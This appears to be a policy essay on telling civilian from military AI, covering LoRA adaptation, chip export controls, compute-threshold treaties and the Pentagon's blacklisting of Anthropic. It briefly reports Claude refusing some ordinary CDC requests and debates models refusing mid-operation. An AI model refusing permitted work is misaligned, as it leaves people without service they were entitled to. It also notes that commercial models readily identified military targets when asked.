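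Hickey also thought American companies' safety rules would offer some protection, because he believed only American companies made frontier models. That protection is weaker now that a South Korean defence company can build on Chinese weights.

### Software, networks and weapons

A finished system combines the model's weights with instructions, databases and other programs. Hickey gives this software a medium rating, but much of it is ordinary. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) examines which military applications people could build with Microsoft's commercial cloud services, and concludes that a language model's ability to summarise and write text directly supports many of them. Someone who saw only the software might not know whether it summarised patrol reports or insurance claims.

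Deployment can be easier to observe if a government is open about it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that it would put a custom ChatGPT on a Pentagon platform with 3 million users. ChatGPT became available on the platform on 31 August for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). xAI's Grok was added the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

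The launch came nearly seven months after the announcement and followed months of security testing, according to Defense One's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Getting a model onto a military network can therefore take far longer than fine-tuning it, which gives other countries more time to notice. But they knew about this case because OpenAI and the Pentagon announced it, and another government could have kept it secret.

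A small model can run without a network. FitzGerald and colleagues built theirs to run on isolated devices, partly because an enemy could destroy a data centre or the connection to it. The original gpt-oss-20b produces about 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air, which is faster than most people read. When the laptop is offline, no company can monitor what a soldier asks the model.

Hardware gets the only high rating because weapons are specialised and other countries can watch how armed forces test and deploy them. But the rating applies to the weapon, not the model inside it. Inspectors could tell a missile launcher from an ambulance, but not whether AI helps aim the missile. Hickey says they would struggle to confirm which model a weapon uses, since engineers can easily change the software.

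### The same weights in a hospital and on a battlefield

Hickey gives the example of an army adapting a medical model for battlefield triage (deciding which patients need treatment first). Two studies from August 2026 come close to providing both the civilian and military parts of this example.

In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) adapted eight open-weight models for hospital use, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family. They used records of 2,083 emergency patients. One Qwen model chose the same urgency level as the hospital's staff in 48 percent of test cases before fine-tuning and 66 percent afterwards. The team ran everything on one local server so that a hospital could keep its patients' data private.

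In *TC3-VLM*, Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen models that can read both text and images for use in battlefield medicine. The team, which included a mathematician from South Korea's military academy, used 374 public videos about treating combat casualties. Their best model scored 4.58 out of 5, about 0.56 points more than before fine-tuning. Language models wrote the training questions and graded the answers, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would help a medic.

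Both teams used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers. For a table $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted table is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ scales the add-on. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 16$, the value in Zhang's experiments and in Kim's best model, $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072, less than 1 percent as many.

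The two teams used different Qwen models. But suppose a hospital and an army download the same model, and each trains its own add-on.

| What differs | Hospital | Battlefield | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on | Trained on patient records | Trained on combat-medicine videos | Anyone who has the file and can test it |
| Data feed | Medical history and vital signs | Video of wounds, often before anyone has taken measurements | The system's operators, or an inspector they let see live data |
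| Permissions | Nurses can open records and get a suggested urgency level | Medics can get treatment advice and perhaps request evacuation | Administrators, and anyone they show the settings and logs |
| Network | A server inside the hospital | An isolated device or a classified network | The army's security staff, or a foreign spy who gets in |
| Connection to weapons | None | None needed, but the army could pass casualty locations to software that plans strikes | Engineers with access to both systems |

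Some of these differences are poor evidence of military use. The hospital also keeps its system on a closed server, for privacy, and rescuers at a train crash have as little data as an army medic. In *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark*, Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman (2025) compared predictions from full hospital data with predictions from the limited data available in a mass-casualty incident, and found a gap between the two. That gap distinguishes hospitals from field emergencies, whether civilian or military.

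The model's advice may be more revealing. Kim and colleagues note that civilian and combat guidelines conflict in several situations where mistakes are dangerous. For example, under American guidelines, a medic who is being shot at should take cover and shoot back before treating anyone. An inspector could recognise a combat model by asking it about such a situation, unless the army had removed the add-on before the visit.

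### Are civilian and military AI the same technology?

Dasdan wrote in December 2025 that civilian and military AI are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts". He argued that restricting only the military side is "structurally impossible" because both sides use the same models, training methods and hardware, and because AI companies would describe all their research as civilian.

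Dasdan's claim is right about the weights but not about the rest of the system, as with the retailer's and the army's delivery schedules. A rule is also possible when civilian and military uses share the same ingredients, as the ban on chlorine bombs shows. The claim is much stronger if it means that outsiders could not check compliance.

He supports his wider argument with the drone war in Ukraine, a country that expected to make 4.5 million drones in 2025. But he describes these drones as physically observable and mostly flown remotely by human pilots. The example shows that countries at war will build whatever helps them, even when others can see it, but not that civilian and military AI are inseparable.

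The time needed to reverse a difference between civilian and military setups matters as much as whether the difference exists. An administrator can swap an add-on or change permissions in minutes, so an inspection would reveal little about how the system is set up the next day. Connecting a model to a missile launcher takes longer, because engineers have to build and test the connection and crews have to learn to use it. More people would know about it, and some of the tests might be visible from outside. For office work such as planning and summarising, Dasdan is close to right, since a defence ministry and a retailer may use the same software on the same cloud.

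Hickey therefore prefers limits on particular weapons to limits on models. He also proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after a 1992 treaty that let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. His version would have countries test each other's models. This would reveal few secrets about models that anyone can already use, but he expects countries to be more careful with military ones. For example, a country might hide a model's ability to find mobile nuclear launchers.

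## AI chips and training compute as the thing to control

Anyone can copy a file of model weights, so governments and treaty designers often focus on controlling the chips that train and run the models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government that wants to limit the supply therefore has few companies to deal with, and inspectors can count chips much as nuclear inspectors count fuel assemblies.

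A chip that has spent a month training a targeting model looks the same as one that has spent the month training a chatbot. Uranium is different because enrichment changes it, so a sample shows how close the material is to use in a bomb. As Hickey points out in *The GPT Dilemma*, computing power meant for climate models could also run simulations for military planners. Counting a country's chips therefore shows how much AI work it could do without showing who the work is for.

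### American limits on chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Officials would refuse most licence applications by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which set out the rule, gives mainly military reasons. It states that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens.

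The bureau scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. It later named this score total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

$$\text{TPP} = 989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800.$$

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which matched the H100's score but had slower links.

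The Bureau of Industry and Security's revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), required a licence for any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also added a test for smaller chips, because a buyer could combine many of them, as buyers of ordinary computers had done under the controls that followed CoCom. This test used performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. For somewhat weaker chips, sellers only had to notify the government and wait 25 days for any objection. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9, just low enough to avoid even the notification.

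The performance limits apply to a Chinese hospital as much as to a missile laboratory. The bureau explained in 2023 that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civilian purposes. Separate rules cover military buyers. For example, sellers could not use the notification route for a military user or purpose, however weak the chip. Applying those rules requires finding out who the buyer is and how they plan to use the chips.

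One commenter on the 2022 rule objected that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China. The bureau agreed that some do, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons depend on advanced chips. So the military case for the controls rests largely on what Chinese engineers could design with those chips, which outsiders can rarely observe.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

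In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 as well, then reversed its decision three months later, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls further in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lets officials consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 falls within both limits, although its TPP, the same as the H100's, is more than three times the original limit.

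Under the new policy, an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The existing bans on military users and uses still apply. The policy also protects American customers. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States or delay American orders.

In July a US Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also deciding which imports to allow, and it admitted the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August, as James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). James thinks they came too late for Nvidia, because Chinese-made chips had taken over the market. Nvidia sold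 $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, but by 17 November it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

By then the United States was also moving to stop Chinese companies from renting time in other countries on chips they could not buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International filled data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

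An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the rental of remote access to AI chips anywhere in the world. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, a measure of computing power) in total to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the American government fears that sellers will pass chips on to China.

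The new limit depends on where a company has its headquarters. Delivery-planning software for JD.com, the Chinese retailer, counts toward the limit just as an arms manufacturer's software would. This avoids having to judge the software's purpose, but only by treating all of a country's companies as a risk.

In January 2025, under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed export controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework. The November rule also removed the control on model weights, which had gone unused.

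### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The AI entries cover models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply when a company deploys abroad a model that contains restricted technology, but not when foreigners use a model over the internet that is hosted on the company's servers. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, so foreign teams could keep adapting published Qwen models for their armed forces.

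China would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the banned group includes the core technology of agents that serve national defence and of large models trained on sensitive national data. These entries do distinguish technologies by user and by data. China can apply this distinction more easily than a foreign inspector could, because its government knows which agents its armed forces use.

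The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November, with a final version to follow. A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) said that a requirement to register exports would apply immediately, even to exports already under way. Like the American rules, the draft restricts what foreigners can get and does not restrict the country's own military use of AI.

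### Thresholds on training compute

Instead of limiting who gets chips, a rule can cover large training runs, whoever carries them out. Developers can estimate the compute for a run in advance. If a model has $N$ weights and trains on $D$ tokens, the number of operations is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Each token takes about two operations per weight to produce an output, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

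The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this level could cause serious harm on a large scale. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in

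$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^4 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}.$$

The 760 H200s in the American rental rule would take just over a year.

A treaty could copy the Act's threshold but leave out its exemption for purely military systems. An army and a chatbot company would then both have to declare a large training run, and inspectors would not have to decide whether a developer was military or civilian. But the size of a run is a poor guide to military use, as these approximate figures show.

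| Training | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1, largest version | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 380 percent |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-8B | $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 18 percent |
| Military adaptation of Qwen3-8B by Park and colleagues, assuming H100-type chips | $2 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.002 percent |

Of the three training runs, the only one carried out specifically for military work is by far the smallest. A compute threshold therefore suits a treaty on the most capable models much better than a treaty on military models.

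### Daley's declared training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes what a treaty on training compute might look like. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on chips covered by the treaty. Monitors would follow the declared runs, and undeclared runs above the threshold would be illegal. Neither country would have to stop or slow down, but each would be warned when the other was training a very large model, and so would have less reason to fear a surprise.

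National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint secretariat would receive narrow reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it could request controlled access to a site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

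Daley sets no numerical threshold, but suppose it is $10^{26}$ operations. A company with 55,000 H100s declares a training run of that size on 50,000 of them, which takes about 58 days at 40 percent of full speed. Even at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the other 5,000 chips could do only about a quarter of the threshold amount in that time. The secretariat could therefore rule out a second run of that size on those chips without knowing whether their use was civilian or military. It would still have to check that the company had no hidden chips and was not sharing a run with another company.

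The secretariat needs to discover an illegal training run before it ends, because a developer can copy a finished model. If the discovery comes later, the other country learns what happened but gets no warning. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that start with tighter inspection.

The arrangement depends on both countries wanting it. Daley assumes that neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leading country thought it could gain a lasting advantage, it would have little reason to warn its rival.

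### When less compute is enough

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train now would take about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years, and its developer would no longer have to declare it. A model can also become more capable without a new training run by doing more computation while answering, as reasoning models do when they work through a problem at length.

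Daley accepts that the threshold would govern a warning sign and would have to change with the technology. But Daley thinks large training runs are still worth monitoring for now, because they need many chips, a lot of power and close coordination, and they leave evidence before anyone can use the model.

Updating the threshold would be awkward, though. Governments raised the old limits on exported computers as ordinary machines got faster. A limit meant to cover models of a given ability would instead have to fall as training methods improved, while cheaper chips would let more companies afford large training runs. Both trends would bring more civilian developers under the treaty every year.

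### What the monitors would learn

One cluster may both train commercial models and run intelligence analysis. A compute threshold avoids the need to tell the two jobs apart, but Vaynman and Volpe's problem of integration remains. Monitors who check chip inventories, network traffic and workloads could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading company trains its models. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, give a precedent from biological weapons, where the United States rejected a proposed verification method partly to protect companies' proprietary information. They expect governments to accept more openness about AI if they think the risks are greater.

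Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore secrets they come across. For instance, a chip might produce a cryptographic proof that a training run stayed below the threshold without revealing the data or the training method.

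Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but a treaty between rivals would require far more. Even very limited reports could reveal a company's schedule if analysts combined them with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. Future AI systems might extract more from stored reports than anyone can today, so a country has to consider what its reports could reveal later as well as now.

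Better analysis can therefore make agreement harder. A country that fears leaks will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country can then demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of leaks. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Scientists could estimate the chance of missing an explosion, but governments had to decide how much risk to accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which would have needed inspectors to check compliance.

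Daley suggests that experts from both countries test monitoring methods together before their governments settle on positions. An international group of scientists did this for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but their work took two decades. For AI, Daley proposes much shorter rounds of testing, which companies, chip makers and independent scientists could begin unofficially.

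## The dispute over military use of Claude

A limit on training compute applies before a model is used. A company can also restrict the uses of a finished model by contract, as Anthropic did when it supplied its Claude models to the US armed forces and intelligence agencies. Anthropic allowed most military work but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it drop both restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it under two laws. One court has struck down the first blacklisting, and another has upheld the second.

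### Company policies on military work

Some AI companies began with a simple line between civilian and military use. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Meta's policy for its Llama models had a similar ban, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and withdrew the promise in February 2025.

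Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for some kinds of military work but not others. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy for Pentagon users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. A Pentagon team could therefore use Claude to help break into a foreign network, but not to run a drone that chose and attacked its own targets. The policy's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, so it gave no protection to a foreign government worried about American spying.

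The Pentagon tolerated these limits for some time. During that period, it granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

### A limit that the supplier could not check

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training the model to refuse some requests, running software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and making customers agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software could only record a risk score for each request, not block it, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

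The two limits in the Pentagon's policy were therefore only promises. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Anthropic also had no marker, like the red dye in low-tax diesel, that it could check for to detect a breach.

Anthropic could still hear about a use from a partner, but a supplier that asks how a customer is using its model may appear to be preparing to interfere. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the news blog Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding,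 and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. But Emil Michael, the under-secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon wanted a term that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept its two restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

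Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

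Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to switch. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal determination followed on 3 March, with a supporting memo in which Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

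### The case for each side

Anthropic's argument about weapons concerned reliability. Language models make mistakes that their developers cannot fully predict. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He presented the limits as knowledge about the product rather than advice on how to fight, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

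Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can lawfully buy much data about people's movements and habits. Analysts once had too little time to combine it all, but an AI model could do so for millions of people. A contract that allowed every lawful use would allow this surveillance too. This argument becomes stronger as models improve, unlike the one about weapons.

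The Pentagon's position was that elected leaders and the law should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a company should have no veto. Its strongest practical argument was that if officers come to rely on a model that has learned to refuse certain requests, it might refuse one in the middle of an operation. Anthropic decides how to train Claude, and nobody can read a model's weights to find out everything it will do. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, called the possibility of such a refusal a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, and thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over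 lawful military uses.

Claude had already refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

The argument about dependence is a good reason to test models thoroughly and keep more than one supplier, but a weaker reason to object to Anthropic's contract. The risk comes from training, so it would remain even if Anthropic accepted every term. The government conceded this in court when it said that Anthropic could secretly change a future model whatever the contract allowed. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. That left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and its competitors. At the same time, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer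 model with strong cybersecurity skills.

Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had told the Pentagon it could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander who needed an exception during a missile attack would have to call a company for permission.

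### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. Both were written with sabotage in mind, but their definitions differ.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
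| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the first definition. She found no evidence that the company planned to sabotage anything, and undisputed evidence that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Her ruling covered the designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

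In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas reached the opposite result under the broader law. He read "manipulate" to include Anthropic's ordinary training, which makes Claude refuse tasks the company wants to prevent. He considered the company's motives irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Katsas accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but said the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would train each one.

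Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate subversion and deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and enforced them honestly. She warned that whichever company replaced it would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security.

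Henderson's reading fits the list of verbs better. Every AI developer trains its models to behave in some ways and not others, so on the majority's reading they all manipulate their products. The law does require the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority let Hegseth make what it called "a clean break" without looking at each way that contractors used Claude. A narrower measure, such as excluding Claude from weapons and keeping it for office work, would have required that inquiry.

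The two courts disagree most directly about free speech. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin thought the contract dispute alone would not have led to the punishment. Michael's memo contains support for both, since it lists Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk. Lin's explanation accounts better for the public announcements and the friendly email of 4 March.

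On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by all its judges, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

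Neither ruling would require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI supplier. The courts disagreed about whether it could also label Anthropic a security risk.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon still had Claude in its systems and had six months to remove it. Those systems reportedly included Maven, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and finding targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

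One strike in the war hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

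Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). His answer fits Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude. No public evidence shows whether Claude helped select the school, summarised a report about it or had nothing to do with it. Even if Maven ran Claude that day, other software or an old database entry could have caused the mistake.

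Anthropic's limits might not have prevented such a strike. Katsas describes the autonomous use at issue as Claude identifying a target, deciding that the conditions for an attack are met and launching the weapon. Under the contract, Claude could have suggested the target if an officer approved the strike.

The speed of the campaign makes this distinction less reassuring. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, and planners may have studied some targets for months, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular strike. But an officer who has a minute to approve a computer's suggestion may add little to it. A contract that requires a person to decide leaves open how much time and information that person needs, and the supplier cannot find out how much they had.

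### What other companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Extracts that OpenAI soon published allow all lawful purposes, but state that the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It said the agreement refers to the rules as they stood at the time, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its policy later.

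OpenAI's terms cover the same subjects as Anthropic's but limit weapons differently. Anthropic wanted to bar Claude from lethal autonomous warfare even where the law allowed it. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without requiring a person to approve every strike. OpenAI's term on weapons therefore adds little to the limits the Pentagon had already set for itself.

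OpenAI relied more on technical control. It said that it would run its models only in the cloud, keep full discretion over its safety software and involve employees with security clearances. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". But if it works as OpenAI described, OpenAI can see and block more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. OpenAI's software could then also block a request during an operation, which is the danger the Pentagon cited when it excluded Anthropic.

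Other companies reportedly accepted broad terms as well. Elon Musk's xAI agreed in February to any lawful use of Grok in classified systems, according to Axios. In April, The Information reported that Google's classified contract allowed "any lawful government purpose". The contract also stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That statement is weaker than a ban, especially because the contract gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

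With these suppliers available, the Pentagon did not need Anthropic's consent. By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). In June a presidential memo had also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. That rule addresses much of the fear about the military's dependence on suppliers and leaves companies free to negotiate over how their models are used, but it does not show what a model learned in training.

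Anthropic's limits would have had more force if every leading company had insisted on them. Even then, a foreign government could not have relied on them, because it was not a party to the contract, had no right to inspect anything, and would have lost any protection they gave as soon as the Pentagon changed supplier.

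## A purpose-based prohibition applied to AI

Anthropic's contract bound only one supplier and one customer, but a treaty could set similar limits for every government that joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an obvious model for the wording. It covers chlorine but still lets waterworks use it, because whether a chemical is banned depends on what its holder intends to do with it. AI models pose a similar problem, since most people who have one mean no harm.

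### An illustrative clause

The clause below is only an illustration. It follows the structure of the convention's Article II, and no government has proposed it.

> 1. No party shall develop, possess, supply or use a prohibited AI system.
> 2. A prohibited AI system is any AI system that can help choose targets or break into computers, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its training data, permissions, connections and scale of use fit that purpose.
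> 3. Permitted purposes are:
> (a) commercial, scientific, medical, educational and other peaceful purposes;
> (b) protection against attack, including tests of a computer system with its owner's consent; and
> (c) military purposes other than killing people without a human decision on each attack, or disabling services that civilians depend on.

An agreed forbidden purpose is the hardest part of the chemical treaty to carry over to AI. Most governments had already renounced gas warfare under the Geneva Protocol when they signed the treaty in 1993, but governments have never renounced military AI. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, write that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compare it to a promise in the late nineteenth century to fight without industrialisation. They think governments could still agree to limit particular military uses,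 which is why paragraph 3(c) names only two.

Even those two would take years to negotiate. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles would be legal but would break the rule if it automatically fired at a crewed aircraft. Governments would also have to decide whether a commander sending fifty drones to hunt for soldiers over a wide area counts as one human decision, fifty or none.

The permitted purposes are easier to copy. The illustration omits the chemical treaty's law-enforcement exception, which caused the dispute over the Moscow theatre siege.

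### A general chatbot

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for the public. When Vals AI tested commercial models, about half identified military targets as soon as the testers asked, so the chatbot probably meets the description in paragraph 2. It therefore needs the exception, as chlorine at a waterworks does. It qualifies easily because the company sells it for homework and office work and has not connected it to any weapon.

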